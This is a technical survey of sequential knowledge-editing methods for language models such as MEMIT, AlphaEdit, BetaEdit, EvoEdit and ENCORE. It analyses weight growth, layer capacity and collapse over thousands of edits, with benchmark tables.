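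Fang and colleagues had already seen weaker results on earlier models from the two families that caused trouble, Gemma and phi. On the first Gemma, CounterFact generalisation was 67.83 with AlphaEdit and 60.36 with MEMIT. On phi-1.5, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 70.79, far below the roughly 99 it reached on their main models. AlphaEdit still beat MEMIT on both, which suggests that these models are hard for locate-then-edit methods in general.

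Suresh and Hariharan did not run MEMIT or ROME on Gemma 2 or Phi-3, so it is unclear whether the failures come from the projection, the search for the new value, or code written for other models.

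## Why accumulated edits shift the balance

Most of the tests so far stopped at 2,000 or 3,000 edits, and the formulas describe one solve at a time. In a longer sequence, each new fact shares the layer with more earlier ones, the weights grow, and every edit starts from a model that previous edits have altered. These effects can change how the editors rank, and which editors move up depends on the model.

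### How many facts fit in a layer

If an editor had to preserve the outputs for all earlier keys exactly, the weight update Δ would have to satisfy Δk = 0 for every earlier key k. Each linearly independent key would then remove one dimension from the input directions that Δ can act on. Once the number of linearly independent keys reached the key dimension, Δ would have to be zero and no further edits would be possible.

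| Model | Entries in a key | Share used by 10,000 independent keys | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 156% | None |
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 70% | 4,336 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 61% | 6,384 |

Editing five layers instead of one doesn't provide five times the room for new facts, because every edited layer receives a key for every fact. AlphaEdit's projector hardly changes that room in Llama 3 8B, where it removes only a few dozen directions.

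No editor in these tests preserves every earlier fact exactly, so the limit is soft. When MEMIT solves for n facts together, the change in each key's output is a weighted mixture of all n residuals. If each key has d entries, the average weight on a fact's own residual is at most d/n. For 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, this maximum is 0.64, so on average at least 36% of the intended change must come from other facts' residuals or be lost.

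A model can still give the new answer under those conditions. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL in batches of 100, and MEMIT scored 94.0 for efficacy under the comparison rule. It scored only 57.9 for specificity, so the crowding may have affected neighbouring facts instead.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 single edits, whereas a joint solution for 10,000 facts still worked. The layer therefore has room for 10,000 facts, and the failure comes from adding them one at a time. On Qwen3-8B, the joint solution's efficacy under the top-prediction rule fell from 97.6 for 2,000 facts to 91.3 for 10,000, a slow decline like the one crowding alone would produce.

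### How fast the weights can grow

The same paper, from November 2026, gives upper bounds on the size of the edited weights, ‖W‖, which is the square root of the sum of their squared entries. Let M be MEMIT's penalty matrix, λC, and let m be its smallest eigenvalue. Without a history term, a single MEMIT edit has the size

‖Δ‖ = |r| |M⁻¹k| / (1 + kᵀM⁻¹k)

Now let x² = kᵀM⁻¹k. The length |M⁻¹k| is at most x/√m, so ‖Δ‖ is at most |r|/√m times x/(1 + x²). That last fraction never exceeds one half. If no residual is longer than ρ, then after t edits

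‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W_0‖ + tρ / (2√m)

The bound is linear in t. For AlphaEdit without a history term, the same steps give a linear bound with the ridge strength μ in place of m.

A history term adds the earlier keys to the matrix that the editor inverts, which becomes

A_t = M + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_tk_tᵀ

and the update is Δ_t = r_t k_tᵀA_t⁻¹. Liu and colleagues assume that the edited keys spread over every direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of A_t is at least αt for some positive α. If no key is longer than κ, edit number t has a size of at most ρκ/(αt). The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t is at most 1 + log t, which gives

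‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W_0‖ + (ρκ/α)(1 + log t)

For a joint solution, the corresponding bound on the growth is ρκ/α, however many facts there are.

A layer with one input and one output illustrates the differences when M, every key and every residual equal 1. Without a history term, each edit adds 1/2 to the weight, for a total of 5,000 after 10,000 edits. With the term, the edits add 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, for a total of about 8.8. Solving for all 10,000 edits jointly adds just under 1.

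The joint solution does so well here because its residuals start from the original weights, so all 10,000 facts have the same target output. In a sequence, a residual of 1 at every step keeps moving the target ahead of the current output. Real editors can behave this way because they search for each new value in the already edited model and add an offset to the layer's current output, so any drift from earlier edits becomes part of the next target. The algebra in the same paper implies that, at a single layer, MEMIT with a history term would match the joint solution exactly if both used the same target values.

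The logarithmic bound also assumes that the edited keys cover every direction in key space, and most experiments make too few edits for that. Since t keys cover at most t directions, Llama 3 8B needs at least 14,336 edits to cover all 14,336 directions. With fewer edits, the argument guarantees only the linear bound. In GPT-2 XL, the assumption could hold after 6,400 edits.

The measurements still rank the editors in the same order as the bounds. Liu and colleagues found that the weights grew rapidly within a few hundred single edits in editors without a history term, and much more slowly in editors with one. With MEMIT and a history term, the weights suddenly grew at around 6,000 edits, just as editing success and accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply. Methods that trim each update after computing it, such as RECT and PRUNE, slow the growth but leave it linear rather than logarithmic,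 and they postponed the collapse of AlphaEdit without a history term by only a few hundred edits.

### When growth feeds on itself

A sudden explosion is possible despite the straight-line bound because ρ, the largest residual, is not fixed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* that the editor's target value vectors get longer as the weights grow.

They start from an exact write and, for simplicity, replace C with the identity matrix:

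Δ = (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / |k|²

This update changes only the part of W that acts along k. Before the edit, that part contributes |v_old|²/|k|² to the squared size of W, and afterwards it contributes |v_new|²/|k|². Therefore

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (|v_new|² − |v_old|²) / |k|²

In their measurements, both |v_new|² and |v_old|² rise roughly in proportion to ‖W‖², but |v_new|² rises faster, so each edit multiplies ‖W‖² by a factor slightly above one and the growth compounds. If each edit enlarged the weights by 0.1%, they would be about 7 times their original size after 2,000 edits and about 22,000 times after 10,000. For MEMIT on Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, the logarithm of the weight size rose almost linearly with the number of edits, which indicates exponential growth.

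This fits the earlier bounds if ρ can change. If each residual is proportional to the current size of the weights, the straight-line argument gives a constant percentage increase per edit, which is exponential growth. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* explains the explosion near collapse in the same way, because its limits on keys and residuals can scale with the weights. With a history term, the permitted percentage increase shrinks as 1/t, so the weights could grow at most like a power of t, much more slowly than an exponential. This again requires edited keys that cover every direction.

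One likely reason the values are longer is that later blocks normalise the hidden state before using it. A change alters the answer only if it is large relative to the rest of the state, so when earlier edits have lengthened the state, the next offset has to be longer too.

The search for the value may add to the problem by running longer than it needs to. Gupta and colleagues found that before editing, Llama 3 8B gave an average probability of 0.49 to facts it recalled. Newly edited facts averaged 0.75 with AlphaEdit, 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.99 with EMMET. On GPT-2 XL, the average was 0.39 for ordinary facts and 0.98 for facts edited with AlphaEdit.

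AlphaEdit's ridge penalty does not break the loop, because it limits the size of an update only relative to its residual. When the residual doubles, so does the update. A more direct remedy is to fix the length of every new value at a level measured on the unedited model. *Norm Anchors* reports that this change alone delayed AlphaEdit's collapse on Llama 3 8B from about 4,000 single edits to beyond 21,000, but delayed MEMIT's only from about 400 to 1,500. Growing values therefore seem to be AlphaEdit's main problem on this model, while MEMIT has others.

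### Edited layers drown out the rest

Larger weights matter because the final hidden state is the sum of every layer's contribution. If two perpendicular contributions have equal length, their sum points at 45 degrees to each. If one becomes ten times as long as the other, the sum lies within 6 degrees of it, so the shorter one hardly affects the direction.

Gupta and colleagues measured this effect in Llama 3 8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. They ran 30,000 Wikipedia examples through the model and compared the lengths of the vectors that each block added. Before editing, layer 8, the last of the five edited layers, accounted for 1% of the total length. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and to almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85% of the total, although the model has 32 layers. The edited matrices grew to about twice their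 original size with AlphaEdit and more than ten times with MEMIT.

Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". The edited layers gain enough weight in the sum to override other parts of the model. This lets the model recall the new facts, but most other tasks depend on the parts being overridden. The shift is also visible after far fewer edits. In *Norm Anchors*, Liu and colleagues recorded the edited layer's representations for 1,000 factual prompts outside the edit set. The representations had moved and spread out much further after 500 MEMIT edits than after 100.

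The idea that large weights cause the loss of general ability is a good hypothesis, but it has not been established. When Gupta and colleagues added a penalty on weight growth to MEMIT, the model kept its general abilities for longer. The same penalty did not appreciably help EMMET on Llama 2 7B, and it lowered the editing scores. Weight growth is therefore probably one of several causes.

### The strongest directions in the weights turn

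A matrix can also change in direction. A singular value decomposition splits W into simple parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and sends the result along one output direction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B from only the parts with the largest singular values. Parts whose singular values made up 5% of the total recovered about 63% of the model's performance on four language tasks.

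Performance was also most sensitive to changes in these dominant directions. Zhang and colleagues added random changes of equal size to different groups of input directions. Changes to the strongest groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest had little or no effect.

During 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, made in 20 rounds of 100, the dominant directions gradually turned. By round 20, they were almost perpendicular to the original ones, and editing success and general ability had also collapsed.

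Performance began to fall quickly after round 10, but the overall similarity between the old and new dominant parts dropped sharply only after about round 15. This order makes it hard to tell which caused which. The turning may have worsened the collapse without starting it.

The turn in the dominant direction may also reflect the weight growth. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 1, so the first input is its dominant direction. If edits add 10 to the second multiplier, the dominant direction turns by 90 degrees, although the layer still multiplies the first input by 3. Edits can overtake the old directions in this way without erasing them, which produces the drowning-out that Gupta and colleagues measured.

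A null-space constraint does not specifically protect the dominant directions. AlphaEdit's projector blocks changes along input directions that are prominent in the sampled keys, whereas the dominant directions are those that W amplifies most. The two sets may overlap, but the projector's construction doesn't ensure it.

### Why protecting old edits protects the model

A history term is meant to preserve earlier edits, but it also slows the loss of general abilities. Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this in the *BetaEdit* paper. According to their theorem, when the updates in a sequence of edits do not conflict, MEMIT's total weight change is always smaller with the term than without it.

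The reason lies in how updates add up. The squared size of a sum is

‖Δ₁ + … + Δ_T‖² = Σ‖Δ_t‖² + 2Σ⟨Δ_s, Δ_t⟩

where ⟨Δ_s, Δ_t⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two updates and adds the results, and the last sum runs over every pair. If many updates push in similar directions, the pair terms dominate. The history term makes it costly to change outputs for earlier keys, which turns each new update away from the previous ones.

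If two edits have keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and residuals of 1, and M is the identity matrix, the first update is (0.5, 0) in either case.

| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Second update | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.24, 0.36) |
| Change to the first fact's output | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Share of the second residual written | 50% | 40% |
| Size of the total change | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The history term reduces the disturbance to the first fact by 40%, at the price of a slightly weaker second write.

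Liu and colleagues use "no conflict" to mean that ⟨Δ_s, Δ_t⟩ is never negative for any pair of updates. They defend this assumption by noting that knowledge leakage grows steadily in practice, which it would not do if updates mostly cancelled out. But the assumption is very strong if taken literally, because the sign of this inner product for two single-fact updates depends on the similarity of their residuals and of their keys. Among thousands of unrelated facts, some pairs will almost certainly be slightly negative. The theorem is more convincing as a description of the average case.

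The conclusion can reverse when edits conflict. In the layer with one input, suppose two edits on the same key have residuals of 1 and then −1. Without a history term, the updates are 0.5 and −0.5, and the weight returns to its original value. With a history term, the second update is only −0.33, so part of the first edit remains. This matters for facts that change more than once, such as who holds an office, because the history term helps preserve the outdated answer.

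The experiments support the theorem where keys are distinct. On Llama 3 8B, after 2,000 single CounterFact edits, efficacy was 95.6 with a history term and zero without it, while MMLU was 59.8 and 10.0 respectively. Liu and colleagues also tried three other ways to restrain MEMIT's weight growth: doubling its preservation weight to 30,000, replacing the earlier keys with keys from randomly chosen subjects, and trimming the updates with RECT. Each slowed the growth somewhat but reduced editing success noticeably more, so the benefit depends on penalising changes to the edited keys.

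The history term fails when the keys are too similar. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking the key from the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so many edits have nearly the same key. After only 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, efficacy was 54.7 with the history term and 26.3 without it. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was zero with or without the term on all three models they tried.

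In the extreme case of the one-input layer with identical keys, edit number s writes only 1/(s + 1) of its residual, so edit number 300 writes about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues expect the same difficulty when many edits concern one subject, or when a long prompt contains several subjects.

### Long runs give different winners

The table shows efficacy on CounterFact in tests of at least 5,000 edits. A collapsed model scores about 50 under the comparison rule and zero under the top-prediction rule.

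| Test | Scoring rule | Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | EMMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 single edits | Top prediction | Llama 3 8B | 87.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | | Qwen3-4B | 85.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | | GPT-J | 74.5 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 single edits | Top prediction | Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | | Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | | GPT-J | 27.2 | 82.6 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 edits in batches of 100 | Comparison | Llama 3 8B | 49.7 | 72.7 | 85.0 |
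| | | Llama 2 7B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 95.0 |
| | | GPT-2 XL | 94.0 | 88.6 | 79.3 |
| 20,877 single edits | Comparison | Llama 3 8B | 51.0 | 66.3 | Not tested |
| | | Qwen2.5 7B | 51.3 | 84.6 | Not tested |
| | | GPT-J | 49.5 | 62.7 | Not tested |

The runs of 5,000 and 10,000 single edits come from *BetaEdit*, in which Liu and colleagues gave all three editors a history term. The batched runs come from Gupta and colleagues, who write MEMIT's objective without one. The longest runs come from *Norm Anchors*, where MEMIT collapsed after about 400 edits to Llama 3 8B, which is typical of MEMIT without a history term.

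When every editor accounts for earlier edits, the best editor depends on the model. After 5,000 single edits, MEMIT is far ahead on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B, while AlphaEdit leads on GPT-J. A partial explanation is that leakage does little harm to GPT-J, as the tests without a leakage penalty showed, so AlphaEdit's weaker protection below its threshold matters less there. It is unclear why leakage harms GPT-J so little.

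Batch size may explain EMMET's results. On Llama 3 8B, EMMET scored zero after 5,000 single edits but 85.0 after 10,000 edits in batches of 100. The batched run changes the weights 100 times instead of 5,000, so the growth has far fewer chances to compound, and each update balances 100 facts against one another. The two runs also used different scoring rules, but 85.0 is far above chance under either. However, the batched run lost much of what the model knew about related subjects, with a specificity of only 49.1, compared with roughly 89 for an unedited model.

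AlphaEdit's specificity in the same run was hardly better, at 52.9. MEMIT had the highest specificity of the three editors on Llama 2 7B (61.0) and GPT-2 XL (57.9). By 10,000 edits, then, the null-space constraint no longer gave a clear advantage on related facts, even over a version of MEMIT that apparently had no history term.

The choice of facts can matter as much as the choice of editor. On Llama 3 8B, again after 10,000 edits in batches of 100, MEMIT collapsed on CounterFact but reached an efficacy of 96.5 on ZsRE, where EMMET scored 97.0 and AlphaEdit 89.3. The growth bounds allow weights to grow faster when residuals are larger. CounterFact has much larger residuals than ZsRE, so editing in its facts should degrade a model after fewer edits.

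Making edits one at a time with a history term produces the same contrast on Llama 3 8B. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT's efficacy was still 93.2 on ZsRE, but it was zero on CounterFact. AlphaEdit had collapsed on both. The ranking reversed on GPT-J, where AlphaEdit scored 88.3 on ZsRE and MEMIT scored zero.

### A collapse at 5,000 edits and an odd recovery

Suresh and Hariharan extended their reproduction of AlphaEdit from 2,000 to 10,000 CounterFact edits. Each cell gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity under the comparison rule.

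| Model | After 5,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 48.3 / 48.9 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 89.7 / 62.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0 / 49.7 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 60.8 / 52.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 49.2 / 49.1 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 48.7 / 51.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.2 / 47.5 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 47.1 / 44.9 |

AlphaEdit worked on all four models at 2,000 edits, but all four were near chance after 5,000. By 10,000, GPT-J had recovered almost completely and Llama 3 8B in part. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

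A full null space is unlikely to explain the failures. If it did, the two models should fail at different points, because 5,000 keys would occupy 78% of the dimensions in GPT-2 XL but only 31% in GPT-J. Adding 5,000 more facts would not free any dimensions either.

Other results make the 5,000-edit scores look suspicious, at least for GPT-J. In the *BetaEdit* tests, AlphaEdit's efficacy on GPT-J was 95.9 after 5,000 single edits, under a stricter rule. Suresh and Hariharan themselves report only a gradual decline in GPT-J's general abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a complete breakdown halfway through. But their later result for Llama 3 8B is close to what Gupta and colleagues found after 10,000 edits (72.7, 63.4 and 52.9). Their results differ on GPT-2 XL, where Gupta and colleagues measured an efficacy of 88.6.

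Scoring errors alone probably do not explain this result, because the fluency of GPT-J's text also fell at 5,000 edits, from 522 to 311, and then returned to 533. Either the edited weights were faulty at that checkpoint, or the model broke down temporarily. A temporary breakdown is possible because Liu and colleagues observed large swings in the size of the edited weights over long editing sequences, especially in GPT-J. However, Gupta and colleagues saw the weights of Llama 3 8B grow at every step in their batched runs.

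The losses in general ability are easier to interpret. On Llama 3 8B, the F1 score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits, with a sharp drop after about 5,000. On MMLU, it fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. A model that gives the same letter every time on a four-choice test with evenly spread answers gets an F1 score of exactly 0.1, so by the end the model may have been doing little more than that on MMLU, although Suresh and Hariharan describe AlphaEdit's decline as gradual and stress that performance never reached zero.

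They also used XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Llama 3 8B held its score until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the other three models. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this kind of behaviour may be less sensitive to editing than factual knowledge. The four models may also have ended up treating safe and unsafe requests alike, which would give them similar scores too. Under either explanation, thousands of edits to ordinary facts had weakened Llama 3 8B's ability to tell which requests to refuse.

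### Whether the original MEMIT baseline had a history term

Fang and colleagues' formula for MEMIT includes a history term. Given these results, however, MEMIT's score of 65.65 on Llama 3 8B, against AlphaEdit's 98.90, suggests that the version they ran did not include it.

The MEMIT baseline in the original test probably had no history term, though only the settings of the original runs could prove this directly. With a history term, MEMIT scored 87.1 on the same model in the *BetaEdit* tests. That run was harder because it made 5,000 edits instead of 2,000, edited one fact at a time instead of 100, and used the top-prediction rule instead of the comparison rule. MEMIT with history should therefore have scored much higher than 65.65 in the original test. Liu and colleagues also class standard MEMIT as an editor without history, and credit Fang and colleagues as among the first to add the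 term.

If so, the history term probably accounts for most of the 33-point gap. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues ran AlphaEdit with its projection but without its history term, and it lasted only a few hundred single edits on any model, much like MEMIT and EMMET without their history terms.

In their reproduction, Suresh and Hariharan conclude that AlphaEdit largely avoids the rapid collapse of earlier editors. However, they took MEMIT's results from the original paper instead of running MEMIT themselves, so the reproduction does not settle the matter.

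## Editors that combine both kinds of protection

Most newer editors fix a particular fault in AlphaEdit or MEMIT, often by adding a protection from the other family. Some keep the projector but add a penalty, or update the projector as edits arrive. Others drop the projector and limit the weight change in another way.

### Restoring the penalty below the threshold

BetaEdit, which Liu and colleagues developed, reduces the leakage below AlphaEdit's threshold by putting the preservation error back into the objective. It minimises

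‖DPK1 − R‖² + λ‖DPK0‖² + ‖DPKp‖² + μ‖DP‖²

With Δ = DP, the solution is

Δ = RK1ᵀP((K1K1ᵀ + KpKpᵀ + λC)P + μI)⁻¹

The new term, λC, adds λ times the eigenvalue of each open direction to AlphaEdit's uniform ridge penalty, μ, along that direction. In the earlier example with two inputs, projection with a ridge penalty of 1 closed 26% of the residual and moved the output for b by 1.06. Adding the new term with λ = 1 reduces that movement to 0.78 and the preservation error from 1.1 to 0.6, but the edit then closes only 19% of the residual.

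If P were the identity matrix, this formula would be MEMIT's with a history term and a ridge penalty, so BetaEdit is also MEMIT confined to a subspace.

BetaEdit also makes the projector protect the directions of earlier edited keys, by building P from λC + KpKpᵀ instead of C. Recomputing P after every edit would take too long, so BetaEdit does it every 1,000 edits and relies on the history term in between. The edited keys enter λC + KpKpᵀ as a sum rather than an average, so one key with a squared length above 0.02 is enough to lift its own direction over the threshold, while a rare name in the Wikipedia sample gets no such protection.

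The table gives efficacy under the top-prediction rule after 10,000 single CounterFact edits.

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BetaEdit | 73.2 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| Without the preserved-key penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 |
| Without earlier edits in the projector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.4 |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B need both changes, while GPT-J hardly needs either. Llama 3 8B kept an MMLU score of 57.4, so it still worked, but it lost about half of its correct answers about neighbouring facts (specificity fell from 21.8 to 10.2).

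The last row of the table is hard to explain. That version has everything MEMIT with a history term has, plus a fixed projector and a ridge penalty, yet on Llama 3 8B it had collapsed by 5,000 edits, when MEMIT with a history term still scored 87.1. One possible reason is a lower λ. MEMIT uses 15,000, but in Liu and colleagues' tests of BetaEdit on this model, 10,000 already restricted the edits too much, while 0 and 10 led to collapse. The ablation may therefore exaggerate how much an editor with a well-chosen λ needs the refresh.

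The refresh helps other editors too. Liu and colleagues added it to EMMET, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT), and all three still worked after 10,000 edits on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. BetaEdit has no clear advantage in short sequences of edits. After 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, it scored 96.8 for efficacy and 19.0 for specificity, while MEMIT scored 99.3 and 21.5.

Each refresh requires an eigendecomposition for every edited layer, on a matrix with 14,336 rows in Llama 3 8B. Refreshing less often saves time, but with no refresh during 5,000 edits, both efficacy and specificity dropped to nearly zero.

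### Closing directions as edits arrive

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, update the projector after every batch and avoid the large eigendecomposition. Their editor first computes PK1, the part of the new keys that lies in open directions. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions, and those with singular values above a threshold become the columns of a matrix Q. The projector for the next batch is

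P′ = P − QQᵀ

If Q keeps every direction in PK1, then P′K1 = PK1 − QQᵀPK1 = 0, so no later edit can change the outputs for these keys. The objective no longer needs a history term, and the update is

Δ = R(K1ᵀPK1 + I)⁻¹K1ᵀP

In the earlier example of two successive edits, the keys were (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and both residuals were 1. With a history term, the second edit moved the first fact's output by 0.24 and wrote 40% of its residual. After the first edit, EvoEdit blocks further updates along the first key's direction, so the second update is (0, 0.44). This leaves the first fact's output unchanged, but the second edit writes only 26% of its residual.

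Exact protection uses up one dimension for every independent key, so GPT-2 XL would have no free dimensions left before 10,000 edits. EvoEdit delays this by ignoring components whose singular values fall below a threshold, which makes the protection approximate again. Lyu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the projector, but the bound adds a term for every batch and is capped at 1. Two orthogonal projectors cannot differ by more than 1 on this measure, so the bound may guarantee nothing over a long sequence.

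In the most direct test of EvoEdit, Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time, and measured accuracy on the first 100 facts just after inserting them and again at the end. Accuracy on the edited prompts fell by 2% with EvoEdit and by 53% with AlphaEdit. On paraphrases, it fell by 7% with EvoEdit and by 34% with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's larger loss is expected, since its history term penalizes changes to earlier edits but doesn't prevent them.

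After 10,000 edits to the same model in batches of 100, EvoEdit scored 98.3 for efficacy, 91.2 for generalisation and 63.9 for specificity under the comparison rule. AlphaEdit scored 66.8, 58.3 and 51.8. Fluency was 614 for EvoEdit and 490 for AlphaEdit. The gap was much smaller after 2,000 edits, when EvoEdit led by about one point on efficacy and two on specificity. The MEMIT baseline in the 2,000-edit comparison is unreliable because its scores for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B are identical, which must be a copying error.

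EvoEdit is also faster than AlphaEdit, mainly because it rearranges the matrix inverse so that the matrix has one row per new fact instead of one row per entry of a key. Other editors can do the same. For 500 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, EvoEdit took 8.9 seconds to compute its updates and projectors, while AlphaEdit took 22.0 seconds to compute its updates. With single edits, EvoEdit took 662 seconds, nearly all of it on the projector, and AlphaEdit took 1,314. These times exclude the search for new values.

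### Reopening directions when facts conflict

BetaEdit and EvoEdit tighten AlphaEdit's constraint. Liu, Zhang and colleagues loosen it in AlphaEdit+ to make room for new keys that overlap heavily with preserved ones. Their editor adds excluded eigenvectors back to the projector one at a time, starting with the least used:

P_mod = P + Σuuᵀ

After each addition, it solves for the update again, and it stops once the objective improves by less than a small threshold. In the two-input example, AlphaEdit could not write anything when the new key equalled the preserved key a. Allowing updates along a's direction again, with a ridge penalty of 1, lets the edit remove half of the residual, the same as MEMIT with a weight of 1.

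The objective of this search covers the fit to new facts, earlier edits and the size of the update. It leaves out the preserved keys, so it does not measure the damage that the search permits. Adding a direction gives the editor more updates to choose from, so the objective never gets worse, and only the stopping rule limits how much protection the editor gives up.

AlphaEdit+ also weakens the history term where edits conflict. Each earlier key gets a weight of one minus its highest cosine similarity (ignoring sign) to any new key. With these weights on the diagonal of a matrix Ω, the update is

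Δ = RK1ᵀP_mod(KpΩKpᵀP_mod + K1K1ᵀP_mod + μI)⁻¹

An earlier key that coincides with a new one gets a weight of zero, so the new fact can overwrite the old one. Overwriting is correct when a fact has changed again, but not when two different subjects happen to have similar keys.

The third change applies to the facts with the largest residuals, by default the top 20%. AlphaEdit+ first sets the target halfway between the current value and the intended one, then moves it closer to the intended value over up to ten rounds, stopping when the score on a small validation set no longer changes much. Every round starts from the same weights, so the result is a single update whose target covers between half and all of the residual.

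On the dataset with high overlap between new and preserved keys, AlphaEdit+ raised efficacy under the top-prediction rule from 78.7 to 98.7 in GPT-2 XL, from 97.2 to 99.8 in GPT-J and from 87.8 to 95.6 in Llama 3 8B. PRUNE, which has no projector, scored 92.5, 96.9 and 91.2 in the same three models. Much of the gain in GPT-2 XL therefore only makes up for a deficit that the projector may have caused. On 200 ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit+ scored 96.8 for efficacy and 25.7 for specificity, compared with 92.5 and 23.4 for AlphaEdit.

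Liu, Zhang and colleagues also removed each change in turn and tested the result on all their conflict datasets. In Llama 3 8B, efficacy fell from 97.0 to 93.8 without the reopened directions, to 93.1 without the conflict weights and to 90.5 without the gradual targets. Keeping the original projector, which leaves those directions protected, also raised specificity from 30.2 to 32.6, as you would expect. In GPT-2 XL, however, it lowered specificity from 29.0 to 25.9, so reopening protected directions does not reduce specificity in every model.

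The repeated solves increased the runtime from 444 to 711 seconds on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, and from 204 to 483 seconds on the dataset with unusually large residuals. In one test, a looser stopping rule cut the runtime from 957 to 685 seconds and lowered the average score slightly, from 70.4 to 69.9.

### Restraining the weights without a projector

ENCORE, from Gupta and colleagues, starts from MEMIT's objective and changes both steps of the edit. In the first step, it stops searching for a new value as soon as the new answer is the most probable one after every random prefix.

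Gupta and colleagues tested early stopping alone on three editors. The table shows efficacy, generalisation and specificity on Llama 3 8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, under the comparison rule.

| Editor | Usual search | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 / 49.3 / 51.3 | 65.8 / 57.6 / 50.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 / 63.4 / 52.9 | 88.4 / 82.1 / 56.5 |
| EMMET | 85.0 / 75.1 / 49.1 | 93.0 / 86.1 / 55.7 |

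The test left every editor's formula for Δ unchanged. Setting a less demanding target in the first step was enough to raise the efficacy of both AlphaEdit and MEMIT by 16 points. The model also kept its general abilities for longer with these two editors, but not with EMMET. With AlphaEdit, the average probability of an edited fact fell from 0.75 to 0.33, below the 0.49 that the unedited model gives to facts it recalls. These edits still generalised better to paraphrases than before, so high certainty does not seem to help generalisation.

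Early stopping also cut the time per edit from 9.4 to 3.4 seconds with AlphaEdit and from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds with MEMIT. ENCORE as a whole is 61% faster than MEMIT on this model, which is almost exactly the saving from early stopping.

The second change is a penalty that keeps the edited matrix close to its original weights, W0. A squared penalty of strength ν, for example, would give

Δ = (RK1ᵀ − ν(W − W0))(λC + K1K1ᵀ + νI)⁻¹

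For the first batch, W equals W0, so this is MEMIT with a ridge penalty. In later batches, the extra term in the first bracket pulls the weights back towards their starting point. This limits the total change, whereas an ordinary ridge penalty limits only each update. But the term also pulls back the changes that store earlier facts, so too strong a penalty would erase edits along with the drift. Gupta and colleagues report that the full method makes 10,000 sequential edits while keeping the original model's performance on other tasks.

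A penalty on distance treats every weight alike, although a small change to one weight may alter many answers and a large change to another may alter none. *FisherEdit* gives each weight its own penalty by minimising

‖ΔK1 − R‖² + ‖ΔKp‖² + λΣF_ijΔ_ij²

F_ij measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to the weight in row i and column j. FisherEdit estimates it by squaring the gradient of the loss on each of its 1,000 MMLU questions and averaging the results. For a small change Δ, the average shift in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions), is approximately a quadratic function of Δ. FisherEdit's penalty keeps the terms of this function that involve single weights and drops those that involve pairs.

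Because FisherEdit drops the pairs, it penalizes some changes that a null-space editor can make freely. In the earlier example with three inputs, the first two entries of every preserved key were equal, so raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount would change no preserved output. FisherEdit still penalizes both changes, because either one alone would do harm. However, it can protect the rows of W whose outputs matter most to later layers, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit apply the same penalty to every row.

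FisherEdit's scores are close to AlphaEdit's. After 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 on Llama 3 8B, FisherEdit scored 99.9, 90.9 and 75.7, and AlphaEdit scored 99.9, 90.8 and 75.0 at the same ridge strength. Over three runs with the edits in random order, specificity was nearly equal (73.9 for FisherEdit and 73.8 for AlphaEdit), but FisherEdit generalised better, at 92.7 against 90.2. Its lead in generalisation was larger on Qwen2.5 7B, where it scored 71.1 against 65.8 for AlphaEdit's best setting.

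Some of the benefit comes from knowing which weights matter, since the control editor with a plain ridge penalty scored 3.5 points lower for specificity on Llama 3 8B. Removing the distinction only for the most important 1% of weights lowered specificity by about half as much. These results come from single runs in one order, though, and FisherEdit's specificity was almost two points lower when the order changed.

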